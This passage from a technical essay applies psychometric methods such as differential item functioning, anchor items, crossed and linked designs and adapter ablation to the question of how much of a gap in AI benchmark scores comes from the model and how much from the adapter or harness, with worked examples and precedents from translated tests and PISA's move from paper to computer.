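To describe DIF rather than detect it, ETS uses a simpler method called standardisation, which averages the difference in pass rates over the strata. In the example, the difference is 20 percentage points in both strata. The average can also be used to calculate the item's effect on the total score. One item that becomes 20 percentage points harder lowers the score on a 200-item test by a tenth of a percentage point, but fifty such items lower it by 5 points, half of model X's lead over model Y. Wallin and Huang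 point out that small effects in the same direction add up, and that effects in opposite directions can cancel in the total but still distort the results for one kind of task.

### Repeated runs are not independent test-takers

The calculation above treats the 400 attempts as 400 separate test-takers. But the 100 attempts in a cell might come from five models run 20 times each, and runs of the same model resemble one another. A model that misreads the adapter's tool notation once will probably misread it in most of its runs, so its second run adds less information than a first run of another model would.

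Correlation between runs of the same model increases the variance of a cell's pass rate by a standard factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per model and ρ (rho) is the correlation. With 20 runs per model and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so 100 attempts carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. If every cell contains different models, the test statistic drops from 16.8 to about 2.5, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The odds ratio is still 2.48, but chance could plausibly explain it.

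Using the same models in both conditions cancels out their differences in ability, but not their differences in how they react to the adapter. In the extreme case, where one model supplies all the attempts in a stratum, more runs would show more precisely how much the adapter hurts that model on that item, but would provide no evidence about other models.

A tester can allow for this by giving each model its own random effect in the analysis, or by resampling whole models instead of single runs to estimate uncertainty. Neither works well with only five models. Adding close variants of the same base model would help little, for the reason Hardy and colleagues gave about leaderboards.

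### Logistic regression and penalised methods

The common odds ratio is an average, so it can hide effects that change direction with ability. Suppose models in the lower stratum passed 50 times directly and 70 times through the adapter, while those in the higher stratum passed 70 times directly and 50 times through the adapter. The adapter helps weaker models and hurts stronger ones, yet the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

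Logistic regression can detect this. It predicts the log-odds of passing from the matching score S, the adapter G (0 for direct, 1 for the adapter) and their product:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

The coefficient β₂ measures uniform DIF and β₃ non-uniform DIF. For the original table, with S equal to 0 in the lower stratum and 1 in the higher, β₂ is −0.85 and β₃ is −0.13. The standard error of β₃ is 0.44 even if every attempt is independent, so there is no evidence of non-uniform DIF, but a moderate amount cannot be ruled out.

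Both methods examine one item at a time and rely on the other items to measure ability. Penalised methods estimate the effects on all items together. The best known is the lasso, which looks for the parameter values that minimise

−log-likelihood + λΣ|δⱼ|

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the responses, δⱼ is the adapter's effect on item j, and λ (not a factor loading here) controls how heavily each effect is penalized. Because any departure from zero adds to the penalty, the procedure sets weakly supported effects to exactly zero. The items with zero effects then define the common scale, so the tester does not have to identify unaffected items in advance.

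The lasso has its own drawbacks, according to Wang, Liu and Harring (2023), in *Statistical Inference for the Penalized EM Algorithm to Test Differential Item Functioning*. The penalty biases the estimates towards zero, which makes ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests unreliable. The lasso may also flag sound items or miss faulty ones, even in large samples, if a technical condition fails. Wang and colleagues propose a corrected test that does not need this condition, but its guarantees hold only as the number of test-takers becomes large, so they offer little assurance when the test-takers are ten models.

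One can refit the model without the penalty, keeping only the effects that the lasso selected. Wallin and Huang note that this reduces the bias but still understates the uncertainty, because the same responses are used both to select the items and to estimate their effects.

### Anchor items

All these methods need to put abilities from different groups on one scale, and they use anchor items to do it. The analyst assumes that an anchor item works the same way in every group, so any difference in how often the groups pass it must come from ability. An item is an anchor because the analyst uses it as one, and it may not be invariant.

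An example from Wallin and Huang, with five items of equal discrimination, shows how much damage a wrong anchor can do. Items 1 to 3 work alike in both groups, but at equal ability the log-odds of passing items 4 and 5 are 0.6 and 0.8 higher in one group. To apply this to adapters, suppose the favoured group is models called directly, the other group is models behind a shared layer, and items 4 and 5 are tasks that need tools. Suppose also that the two groups have the same average ability and that the analyst picks item 5 as the anchor.

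| | True advantage of direct models | Estimate with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Item 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average ability | 0 | 0.8 |

The estimates now overstate the ability of the directly called models. The three sound items seem to be biased against them, and the worst item seems unbiased. More data would not expose the mistake, because both columns predict the same responses. Adding 0.8 to every ability in the group and subtracting 0.8 from every item's advantage leaves each chance of passing unchanged.

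Matching models on total score does not avoid the problem, because the total score then serves as the anchor. Suppose half the items need tools and the layer lowers scores on each of those by 20 points. Every model behind the layer then loses 10 points from its total score. The tester therefore compares each one with less able models that are called directly, and underestimates how much harder the layer makes the tool items.

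Analysts often try to find anchors from the data. One approach, purification, matches on all items, removes those that seem to have DIF, recomputes the scores and repeats until the set stops changing. Other approaches rank the items by their apparent DIF or add anchors one at a time. These procedures are circular because the current anchors affect which items appear to have DIF, and those results determine the next anchors. Wallin and Huang stress that a set of anchors may stabilise without being invariant. Using only a few anchors makes the link between the groups imprecise, but a longer list is more likely to include an item with DIF.

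Testers can often read an adapter's code, an advantage they don't have when comparing people. If the adapter changes only tool schemas and late system messages, questions with neither are reasonable anchors, and testers can justify that choice without relying on the scores. This justification is weaker when part of the translation happens behind a vendor's endpoint, and it fails if the adapter also changes something that affects every request, such as reasoning effort.

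When discriminations are equal, the difference between two items' estimates can be measured without an anchor, because a shift in the scale changes every item's estimate by the same amount. In the table, the advantage on item 5 exceeds that on item 1 by 0.8 in both columns. A tester can therefore show that an adapter affects a tool item and a plain question differently, but cannot tell from the responses alone which of the two it has altered.

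### Partial invariance and alignment

A comparison can still be sound when some items are faulty. Under partial invariance, the analyst keeps the parameters of some items equal across groups and lets the others differ. If 160 of 200 items behave alike through two adapters, those 160 can fix the scale while the remaining 40 have separate difficulties for each adapter. The comparison is then sound if the 160 are invariant, so the analyst has to identify invariant items, as in anchor selection.

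Other methods do not require any item to be exactly invariant. Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that adapter effects on items are distributed around zero with a small variance that the analyst chooses. That choice can affect the result, particularly when data are limited, so Wallin and Huang advise trying several values.

The alignment method was designed for comparing many groups, often countries. It begins with a model in which every group has its own item parameters. It then searches for a mean and spread of ability for each group that, as far as possible, leave large differences on a few items and negligible differences on the rest, rather than moderate differences on every item. The method would suit an adapter with one specific fault, such as mishandling tool errors, much better than one with many small, unrelated faults.

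A related rule chooses the scale that minimises the sum of the absolute item effects. When discriminations are equal, this sets the median effect to zero. In Wallin and Huang's example, the effects are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the median is already zero and the rule recovers the true effects. If a third item also favoured the directly called models by 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the two items with no true effect would appear to favour models behind the layer.

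Testers can also require the effects to add up to zero, which places the zero point at their mean. In the original example the mean is 0.28, so the three sound items would again appear faulty. Wallin and Huang conclude that the responses alone cannot justify either rule. The choice depends on how many items the adapter is likely to affect, and the adapter's code and the transcripts are better evidence of that than model fit.

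An adapter fault often affects a recognisable set of items, such as all those that use tools. SIBTEST, another method in the review, can test such a set as a bundle by comparing total scores on it at equal ability. This makes better use of scarce data than 40 separate tests would, provided the tester defines the bundle before seeing the results.

### Prompt configurations as groups: DOVE and PrismEval

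Researchers have applied a DIF model to language models with prompt formats as the groups. The data came from DOVE, a public collection of model answers. To build it, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, took 7,800 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and varied five features of the prompt:

- the labels on the answer options, such as Roman letters or numerals (6 versions)
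- the separator between options (7)
- the order of the options (6)
- the wording of the instructions (13)
- whether the prompt included five worked examples (2)

Multiplying these gives 6,552 configurations for each question. The full collection has more than 250 million answers from five small open-weight models (three Llama, one OLMo and one Mistral).

On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1 to 99 per cent depending on the prompt. This range probably reflects the position of the answers more than common sense, because some prompts always put the correct answer first, and a model that favours one position could reach both extremes without understanding any more or less. Other effects were smaller. Rewording the instructions changed Mistral's average accuracy by 8 per cent. The best format also differed between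 models, with Greek labels giving OLMo its highest average accuracy but Mistral only its third highest. Worked examples reduced the variation in scores but did not eliminate it.

A doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), analyses 6,005 of these configurations with a method called PrismEval. Each configuration is a group, as a country would be in an international examination. Estimating a separate difficulty for every question in every group would require an impractical number of parameters, so PrismEval uses a random item-effect model. Wallin and Huang describe a model of this kind for combinations of human characteristics. In terms of prompts, it has the form

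difficulty of item j under configuration s = main effects of the prompt's features + uⱼₛ

The main effects cover what each feature does by itself, such as the effect of using numerals as labels. The random term uⱼₛ covers what they leave unexplained when features combine. Its mean is zero, and each item has its own variance. A variance of zero means that the main effects explain all the changes in the item's difficulty, while a large variance means that some combinations make the item much easier or harder than the main effects predict. The model also pulls estimates for groups with little data towards the value that the main effects predict, which helps when each group contains only five models.

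PrismEval found that the models' scores depended strongly on the prompt and that some models were consistently more sensitive than others. Only a few tasks had difficulty shifts of their own, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. In simulations, the method recovered the correct parameters when there were enough configurations.

The finding about sensitivity is the most relevant to rankings, because a format that lowered every model's score by the same amount would not change their order. But five small models are too few to show how sensitivity varies among language models in general, even though the thousands of configurations make the estimates for these five precise.

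### Adapters as the groups

PrismEval had 6,005 prompt configurations, but a tester comparing adapters may have only three, which is too few to estimate a variance precisely. If the adapters' effects are normally distributed, a 95 per cent interval for their standard deviation would run from about half to six times the estimate. The tester would do better to give each adapter its own fixed effect on each kind of item and draw conclusions about those three adapters only.

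Alternatively, the tester could build many adapters from a list of features, as Habba and colleagues built prompts. Combining four treatments of a late system message (keep, move, relabel or delete), two tool notations, three effort settings and the choice to keep or drop earlier reasoning would give 48 configurations. The tester could then use the main effects to identify which feature causes the harm, and the random terms to identify which items particular combinations make harder. But many of the 48 would match no adapter in use, and a long agent task costs far more to run than a multiple-choice question.

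Habba and colleagues designed their variations to preserve each question's meaning. An adapter that relabels a message also keeps its words, but one that deletes the message changes the task. DIF from such an adapter would suggest that the item depended on the missing message, whereas in PrismEval it suggested that the item was ambiguous. A transcript of the request as sent could confirm this dependence.

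Hosted models are also difficult to study because commercial services alter prompts in undisclosed ways, which is partly why Habba and colleagues used models they could run themselves. A study of adapters has to include those alterations because they are part of what it measures, so the tester may know each group's name but not how its prompts are altered.

### When the condition changes ability itself

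DIF methods compare test-takers of equal ability, which assumes that a test-taker's ability does not depend on the testing conditions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, argue that this assumption fails for translated benchmarks. They call matching on ability "ill-defined" there because the language changes how well models perform.

Their study tested 102 models on the mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models on the general questions of Global MMLU in seven. When a model scores lower in Swahili than in English, the Swahili items may be harder, or the model may be worse at reasoning in Swahili. Giving the same models both versions does not separate these explanations. Assuming that a model is equally able in both languages attributes the whole difference to the items, while matching on scores assumes that a given score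 means the same in each language, which is what is in doubt. An adapter that discards reasoning or lowers effort poses the same problem.

Dhar and colleagues nevertheless ran a DIF test, using anchor items instead of assuming equal ability. They aligned each language's scale with the English one using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than expected from the alignment.

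On MGSM, an average of 48.3 per cent of the tested items had significant DIF, and the difficulty of tested items shifted by an average of 1.14 on the log-odds scale. On Global MMLU, the figures were 31.8 per cent and 1.50. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change a model's chance of passing by roughly 22 percentage points on an item that it would otherwise pass half the time. Swahili had the highest share of affected items on Global MMLU (69 per cent) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63 per cent).

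The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Dhar and colleagues chose the anchors from the same responses they then tested, so their anchor selection was circular. The models also came from a public leaderboard, and if many are closely related, the standard errors are too small and the test flags too many items. But chance probably doesn't explain most of the effect. With a hundred independent models, the sampling error in a difficulty shift would be around 0.3 for an item of medium difficulty, well below the average shifts they found.

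The study tested only difficulty, because discrimination varied too much between languages to supply anchors. On MGSM, the agreement between item rankings across languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means identical rankings in every language. If adapters behave similarly, non-uniform DIF will be much harder to establish than uniform DIF.

PrismEval answers the objection by dropping the assumption that a model's ability stays the same. The thesis holds that a prompt configuration changes both how difficult a task is and how capable the model is, and its framework is meant to account for both. An item then shows DIF if it is harder or easier than expected from the model's ability under that configuration. For an adapter that discards reasoning, the tester would check whether performance drops more on the lamp item than on the model's other tasks.

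That question is clear, but narrower than the one a tester usually starts with. As in the five-item example, the tester cannot tell from the responses whether a shift common to all items comes from the model or the items, so a DIF analysis may record it as lower ability and flag no items. To attribute the shift to the adapter, the tester needs other evidence, such as the same model's scores through a different connection.

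## When model and adapter effects can be told apart

A tester who wants to know how much of a gap in scores comes from the adapter can start by writing each score as a sum:

y_ij = μ + M_i + A_j + (MA)_ij + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the score of model i through adapter j, and μ (mu) is the average over all models and adapters. M_i is the model effect, which is how many points model i scores above or below that average, and A_j is the same difference for adapter j. The interaction (MA)_ij is the part of the adapter's effect that differs from model to model, and ε_ij is random variation. Whether the tester can separate these parts depends on which models ran through which adapters.

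### One adapter for each model

Let X score 70 per cent through a direct connection and Y score 60 through an adapter. Leaving chance and the interaction aside, the gap is

(M_X − M_Y) + (A_direct − A_adapter) = 10

The ten-point gap between X and Y gives one equation with two unknowns, the difference between the models and the effect of the adapter. X may be ten points better and the adapter may have no effect. The models may be equally good and the adapter may have lowered Y's score by ten points. Or Y may be three points better and have lost 13 points to the adapter. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, because raising Y's model effect by any amount and lowering the adapter's effect by the same amount leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

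Adding models would help no more than adding items if each model still had only one adapter. With ten models in each group, the tester could rank the models within a group, but the data would fit equally well if every model behind the adapter were 5 or 15 points better than its score indicated.

A Bayesian analysis still returns an answer because it starts from assumptions, called priors, about how large each effect is likely to be. If the analyst assumes that model effects have a standard deviation of 6 points and adapter effects one of 3, the variances are 36 and 9, so the analysis attributes four-fifths of the gap, 8 points, to the models and 2 to the adapters. If the analyst assumes 6 points for both, the split becomes 5 and 5, although the data have not changed. Even with unlimited items, the 95 per cent interval for X's advantage under the first assumption runs from about 1 point to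 15. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fit a Bayesian model to agent leaderboards and warn in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that priors can produce an estimate for a poorly supported comparison but cannot supply evidence that links disconnected parts of the data.

If two terms always occur together, no measure of fit can tell them apart. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, therefore puts identifiability ahead of any choice between statistical models. Agent benchmarks often have this problem because they usually test a model combined with a scaffold. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) points out that an "ability" estimated from such results partly reflects the scaffold.

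### A shift that DIF tests miss

A DIF test cannot detect an adapter that makes every item harder by the same amount. Suppose the adapter runs every request at a lower reasoning effort, which reduces the log-odds of passing by 0.5 on every item. A model that would pass three items 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time through a direct connection passes them 71, 48 and 29 per cent of the time through the adapter. If every item has a discrimination of 1, a directly connected model whose ability is 0.5 lower has the same pass rates. As with the wrongly chosen anchor, harder items and lower ability produce the same pattern of responses, so the DIF test flags no items and the ability estimate absorbs the whole loss.

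Translated tests have the same weakness. Badham, Oliveri and Sireci (2025), in *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments*, point out that linking two language versions of a test through items without DIF cannot rule out that every item is harder in one language.

Researchers sometimes hope to find a uniform shift across items. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, separate a treatment's effect on the thing being measured from its effects on particular items, which they treat as differential item functioning (DIF). If a teaching programme helps pupils equally on every item, we would naturally conclude that they learned something. An adapter that hurts a model equally on every item leaves the same statistical pattern, so only knowledge of how the scores were produced can distinguish a change in ability from an adapter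 effect.

### Confounded, crossed and linked designs

The remedy is to run at least some models through more than one adapter.

| Design | Who runs where | What the tester learns | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | X directly, Y through the adapter | The gap between two combinations of model and adapter | The size of the adapter's effect |
| Crossed | Every model both ways | The gap between models under each adapter, the average adapter effect and the interaction | Nothing about missing combinations |
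| Linked | X directly, Y through the adapter, bridge models both ways | An estimate of the score Y would have had directly | That Y reacts to the adapter as the bridge models do |

Suppose two more models, P and Q, are tested in a crossed design. P scores 65 directly and 52 through the adapter, while Q scores 66 and 63. The adapter lowers P's score by 13 points and Q's by 3, an average of 8. Q leads P by 1 point directly and by 11 through the adapter, so its average lead of 6 describes neither condition. The interaction for each cell is its score minus the model's average, minus the condition's average, plus the overall average. For P's direct score, this is 65 − 58.5 − 65.5 + 61.5 = 2.5, so P scores 2.5 points higher directly than the two main effects alone would give.

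Several recent experiments use crossed designs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models in four configurations on every case from four safety benchmarks. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models through seven harnesses on 274 tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also repeated its runs, so it could split the variation in scores into model, harness, interaction and run-to-run differences. Because every combination has the same number of runs, these four parts add up exactly to the total variation.

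Repeated attempts matter most for single items. If Y attempts the lamp refund once through each adapter and fails with only one, the tester cannot tell whether that combination of model, item and adapter tends to cause failure or the failure was due to chance. Total scores are less affected because the other items provide some repetition.

Even a crossed design measures the adapter only as a package. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, for example, acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of a scaffold's architecture from that of the prompts inside it. The split between adapter effect and interaction also depends on which models are included, because the adapter effect is an average over them. In *Harness-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.62 points higher with the Goose harness than the main effects predicted. Removing Qwen3.8 from the calculation reduced that figure to 1.92, though none of GLM's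 own scores had changed. The gap between two models under one adapter does not depend on which other models are included, so it is safer to report.

Crossed designs are expensive, and public leaderboards seldom come close to one. Hardy and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark. Eight of the benchmarks share one scaffold. The ninth, Online-Mind2Web, is linked to them by a different scaffold, which it shares with AssistantBench.

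Such data form a network with a line between each model and each scaffold it ran with. Two models can be compared, at least in principle, if a path of lines joins them. When Hardy and colleagues removed AssistantBench, the scaffold on Online-Mind2Web lost its connection to the wider network, yet the estimates barely changed. This stability offers limited reassurance, because the analysis assumes that all scaffold effects come from one distribution, and that assumption can keep estimates steady where the data no longer support them.

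### A bridge model that reverses the ranking

Suppose the tester can run X only directly and Y only through the adapter, but can run P both ways. P then serves as a bridge model. It lost 13 points to the adapter, so the tester adds 13 to Y's score:

60 + (65 − 52) = 73

Y overtakes X, which scores 70. With Q as the bridge, the correction is 3 points, so Y rises only to 63 and X stays ahead by 7. Averaging the two bridges' corrections puts Y at 68, 2 points behind X.

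The calculation is valid only if the adapter lowers Y's score by as much as it lowers the bridge's. In the opening equation, this means that the interaction term must differ between the two connections by the same amount for Y as for the bridge. This can't be checked from the scores of X and Y. The bridge still narrows the question, because X is the better model under a direct connection unless the adapter lowered Y's score by more than ten points.

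P loses ten points more than Q when tested through the adapter, but chance could account for part of that difference. Suppose the test has 200 items and each model attempts each item once per connection. Through the adapter, P fails 40 items that it passed directly and passes 14 that it had failed. For Q, the corresponding numbers are 20 and 14. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between their losses runs from about 1 point to 19, so an interaction between model and adapter is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

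The correction also adds the bridge's noise to the comparison, so Y's corrected lead of 3 points over X has a wider interval (about −9 to 15) than the uncorrected gap. *Harness or Model?* (2026) shows how imprecise a real correction can be. In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 80 coding tasks through its developer's harness and a neutral one. It solved 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks with the developer's harness, with an interval from 10 points fewer to 7.5 more.

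### The scale of the correction

Adding 13 points treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale. This cannot be right near the top, because a model that scores 90 per cent through the adapter would be corrected to 103. Correcting in log-odds avoids impossible scores, but it is only approximate for a total score because items differ in difficulty. The table compares the two corrections and includes another possible bridge, R, which also loses three points but scores close to the maximum.

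| Bridge | Direct | Adapter | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds | Y corrected in points | Y corrected in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 65 | 52 | 13 | 0.54 | 73 | 72 |
| Q | 66 | 63 | 3 | 0.13 | 63 | 63 |
| R | 96 | 93 | 3 | 0.59 | 63 | 73 |

Q and R lose the same number of points, but their losses have very different implications for Y. R had few points to lose, and on the log-odds scale the adapter lowered its score slightly more than P's. P and R therefore seem to react differently to the adapter when the change is measured in percentage points, but almost the same when it is measured in log-odds. Q differs from P on both scales, so a change of scale cannot explain that difference.

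Choosing a bridge that scores close to Y avoids most of the disagreement between the two methods. With P as the bridge, which scores 52 to Y's 60, the methods differ by one point.

### Choosing bridge models

The nearest human counterpart to a bridge model is a bilingual student who takes a test in both languages. Badham and colleagues say such students should be about equally proficient in both languages and representative of the students who speak only one. In a study they describe, Ong and Sireci gave bilingual students a mathematics test in English and Malay, some starting with one language and some with the other. Seven of the 40 items showed differential item functioning (DIF). Linking the two versions gave an adjustment of 2 points with those items included and 1 point without them.

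For adapters, a bridge is representative if it is similar to Y in whatever the adapter changes. If the layer discards earlier reasoning, a bridge that never reuses its reasoning will lose nothing, so the correction will be too small. If the layer uses OpenAI's tool format, a bridge trained on that format may do well where Y struggles. The tester can check the documentation for such features before running anything, which is better than choosing a bridge after seeing which ranking it produces.

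*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules, using five harnesses. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly with a harness that adds a reviewer, and 82.1 per cent with one that makes the model search for the bank's policy. For DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. A tester who used Qwen to link these two harnesses would therefore correct scores by 11.5 points, while one who used DeepSeek would probably correct them by very little. The overall test for whether harness effects differ across models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so this contrast is only suggestive.

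A correction may not carry over to other tasks either. In *Harness or Model?*, the harness that worked better for Opus 4.8 on one kind of task worked worse on another. The bridge should therefore attempt the same items as X and Y, or at least the same kinds of items in the same proportions.

Using several bridges gives a better estimate of the average loss than using one, but the loss of any further model remains uncertain. Suppose ten bridges lose 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The tester now knows the average loss fairly well. But even if Y is a typical member of the same population, its change in score could plausibly be anything from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 20. Since X stays ahead only if Y lost less than ten points, the order of X and Y remains unsettled. Another hundred bridges would narrow the range only slightly, because the models themselves differ in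 how much they lose.

Hardy and colleagues advise testers with unbalanced data to look for informative anchors to bridge conditions. The most informative benchmark in their leaderboard was CORE-Bench Hard, especially when run with its own scaffold, which separated strong models from weak ones well. Removing this scaffold greatly increased the uncertainty, even though it had fewer connections than the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. The same applies to the items used in a bridge, because items that all models pass or all models fail add connections to the network but little information.

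A tester can also check how stable a link is. Badham and colleagues describe how Rapp and Allalouf linked forms of Israel's college entrance test, first within one language and then across languages. For one target language, the discrepancies across languages were about ten times as large as those within it. A tester comparing adapters could similarly run the bridges twice through the same adapter. If the two runs differ by one point, but changing the adapter moves some bridges by 3 points and others by as many as 13, chance is unlikely to explain the spread.

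### PISA's move from paper to computer

The closest precedent in human testing comes from PISA, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test of 15-year-olds. In 2015 most participating countries switched from paper to computers. A drop in a country's score since 2012 could then mean that its students had become weaker or that the computer version was harder. Comparing the two years' results alone would have confounded the change in students with the change in test format.

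To separate the effects, the OECD ran a field trial before the main test. *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* explains that 58 national centres planned to switch to computers and that the trial assigned students at random within each school. The plan was for 23 per cent of students to take old items on paper, 35 per cent the same items on computer and 42 per cent new items on computer. No student took the same items both ways, but random assignment made the first two groups equally able on average. A difference between them could therefore be attributed to the computer even if it affected every item equally, a uniform shift that a DIF test alone would miss.

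The OECD then compared three statistical descriptions of the mode effect, the difference that the medium makes:

- The computer makes every item harder or easier by the same amount.
- The computer changes each item's difficulty by its own amount, which is the same for all students.
- Answering on a computer requires an additional ability, so the effect differs from student to student.

The version with a single shift fitted worst. The version with an additional ability fitted slightly better than the item-by-item version, but their scores correlated at 0.999, so the OECD chose the item-by-item version, which is simpler. Items kept nearly the same order of difficulty on paper and computer, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.95 in each subject. Most of the estimated effects made items harder on computer and some made them easier, but many were too small to be significant. The OECD linked the new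 results to the old scale through the items without a significant effect and let the difficulty of the others differ between paper and computer.

This correction assumes that the effect on each item is the same in every country. The OECD tested the assumption and found a significant remaining difference between paper and computer in two of 57 national samples in mathematics, one in reading and three in science. It warned that the national samples were too small to detect small or moderate effects.

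Critics have focused on that weakness. John Jerrim and colleagues reanalysed the trial data from Germany, Ireland and Sweden. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison?* (2018) reports that students who took the computer version scored much lower, in some cases by around 20 PISA points, which it equates to six months of schooling. One standard deviation is about 100 PISA points. In science, the gap was 0.25 standard deviations in Germany but only 0.07 in Sweden. When the researchers kept only the items that the OECD considered unaffected, the gaps in reading and mathematics shrank to about 0.1 standard deviations. The science gap remained at about 0.2 in Germany but fell to 0.03 in Sweden.

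A gap can remain among "unaffected" items because effects too small to be statistically significant may still be real and add up. FFT Education Datalab also complained that the OECD had published relatively little about how well its correction worked.

According to Tes' *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*, the OECD replied that the trial was not designed to measure mode effects in individual countries, and that the results that allowed for non-equivalent items agreed with its own. The sample sizes support the first point. About 1,240 German students took the old items, and roughly two-thirds of them answered science questions, so the German gap has a standard error of around 0.07. Sweden's gap has a similar standard error, so the difference of 0.17 between the two countries' remaining gaps could be chance. But the trial is also too imprecise to show that one correction suits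 every country, and Germany's remaining gap is hard to attribute to chance alone.

The OECD estimated an average effect from many countries and applied it to each one, including Germany, just as a tester estimates a loss from bridge models and applies it to Y. Even an accurate average can be wrong for a particular country or model.

### What models allow that people do not

Random assignment was necessary in PISA because students remember questions and get tired, so answering an item on paper would affect how they later answered it on a screen. If a model's weights stay fixed and each conversation starts afresh, no attempt affects the next, and a tester can give the model the same item through both connections, hundreds of times if the budget allows. The tester can therefore directly observe the adapter's effect on a particular model, while PISA could estimate the effect of switching from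 paper to screen only for groups of students.

When comparing direct and adapter runs of a hosted model, the tester has to switch off any memory that persists between conversations and restore the test environment after each attempt, so that a refund from one run is not still in the shop's database during the next. Developers also update their services. If all the direct runs take place in March and all the adapter runs in May, a change in the model would look like an effect of the adapter. Alternating the two connections over the same days prevents this.

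No study design can supply scores for a combination of model and interface that does not exist. If a developer offers a closed model through only one interface, the tester can never observe the model's score without that interface. The tester also can't observe the score without any translation behind the vendor's endpoint, because it applies to every request. Its effect is therefore measured as part of the model effect. Sometimes a combination is missing only for certain items. For example, a tester could run GPT-6 Astra through Chat Completions on plain questions but not on the lamp refund.

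The tester may still be able to put an upper limit on how much the adapter lowered Y's score. Suppose Y failed 80 of 200 items through the adapter, and the logs show that the adapter altered the request or the reply in only 14 of those failures. Even if Y would have passed all 14 through a direct connection, its score would rise only from 60% to 67%, still below X's 70%. The tester can do this without a bridge model, but only if the logs are complete and the adapter left the other requests unchanged. If the adapter also lowered the reasoning effort on every request, it could have caused any of the 80 failures.

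## Adapter ablation: changing the connection and holding the model fixed

An adapter ablation changes or removes part of the adapter while the model and the items stay fixed. In the last example, the tester could not tell from the logs how many of Y's 80 failures came from a lowered effort setting. The tester could find out by restoring the setting, changing nothing else and running the items again. A crossed design measures how the whole adapter affects each model's score, whereas an ablation looks for the part responsible.

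### The procedure

1. Fix the weights, the items, the sampling settings, the token limits, the test environment and the grader.
2. Run the items through the most direct call available, as a baseline.
3. Record the exact text that the model receives through each connection, and compare the two.
4. Swap one component of the adapter at a time, then swap components in combination.
5. Repeat every configuration, including the unchanged baseline.
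6. Compare the results item by item.

Even the most direct call involves some translation. With open weights, the tester can build the token sequence from the developer's chat template and send it straight to the serving software, but this still requires a template and usually a parser. The baseline is therefore the connection with the fewest unchecked parts.

Comparing the texts takes little effort and no statistics. If a layer moves the notice about the broken refund tool to the start of the conversation, the tester can see the change in a single request. If the two token sequences match, the translation of the request cannot explain a gap in scores, and the tester can turn to the settings and the handling of replies. As LiveKit points out, a well-formed tool call that appears in the transcript as plain text also means that the request arrived intact, since the model must have seen the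 tool's schema to write it.

Two adapters can send a model the same text and still run it under different conditions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a tool-calling failure in a pre-release version with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote a complete tool call, then kept generating and made up the tool's result. An outside contributor, OnPrem.ai, traced the failure to a faulty generation configuration. This file sets when the model stops, among other things, and is separate from the prompt, so comparing prompts would not have revealed the fault.

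Settings need a separate check, because an endpoint can ignore them. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three coding harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code sent a reasoning-effort setting to two Qwen models that Liu and Han served with vLLM. A single-prompt test showed that vLLM's Anthropic-compatible endpoint ignored the setting. The amount of reasoning per step under Claude Code also differed by only 3 to 6 per cent from the amount under a harness that sent no effort setting.

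### Comparing results item by item

McNemar's test suits an ablation because the model attempts the same items through both connections. The test uses only the items whose outcomes differ. Model P from the bridge example passed 40 of 200 items only through the direct connection and 14 only through the adapter. If the adapter made no difference, each of those 54 items would be equally likely to fall into either group, and a split of 40 to 14 or a more uneven one would occur about 5 times in 10,000. For Q, with a split of 20 to 14, the figure is about 4 in 10, so Q's three-point loss could easily be due to chance.

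Pairing the items makes the test more sensitive. If the tester treated P's two scores as coming from separate samples, the p-value would be about 0.008 instead of 0.0005.

Short tests can still miss real differences between connections. With five disagreements, the exact test cannot reach the 5 per cent level even if all five favour the same connection, because that happens by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6 per cent of the time. Liu and Han's coding runs typically disagreed on about 6 of 45 hard tasks. At that rate, the largest possible difference is about 13 points, and the exact test would detect it only about half the time with 45 tasks. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

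The baseline needs repeating because some outcomes change even when the tester changes nothing. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 three times in an unmodified Claude Code, and it passed 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 tasks. Across the three pairs of runs, 6 of 135 outcomes differed. They then removed the file-editing tools, so that the model had to edit through the shell, and it passed 36 and 37 tasks in two more runs. The first of these runs differed from the three unmodified runs on 16 of 135 outcomes, but the second differed on only 7. A tester who had only the first run might have concluded that removing the tools changes the result on about one task in eight.

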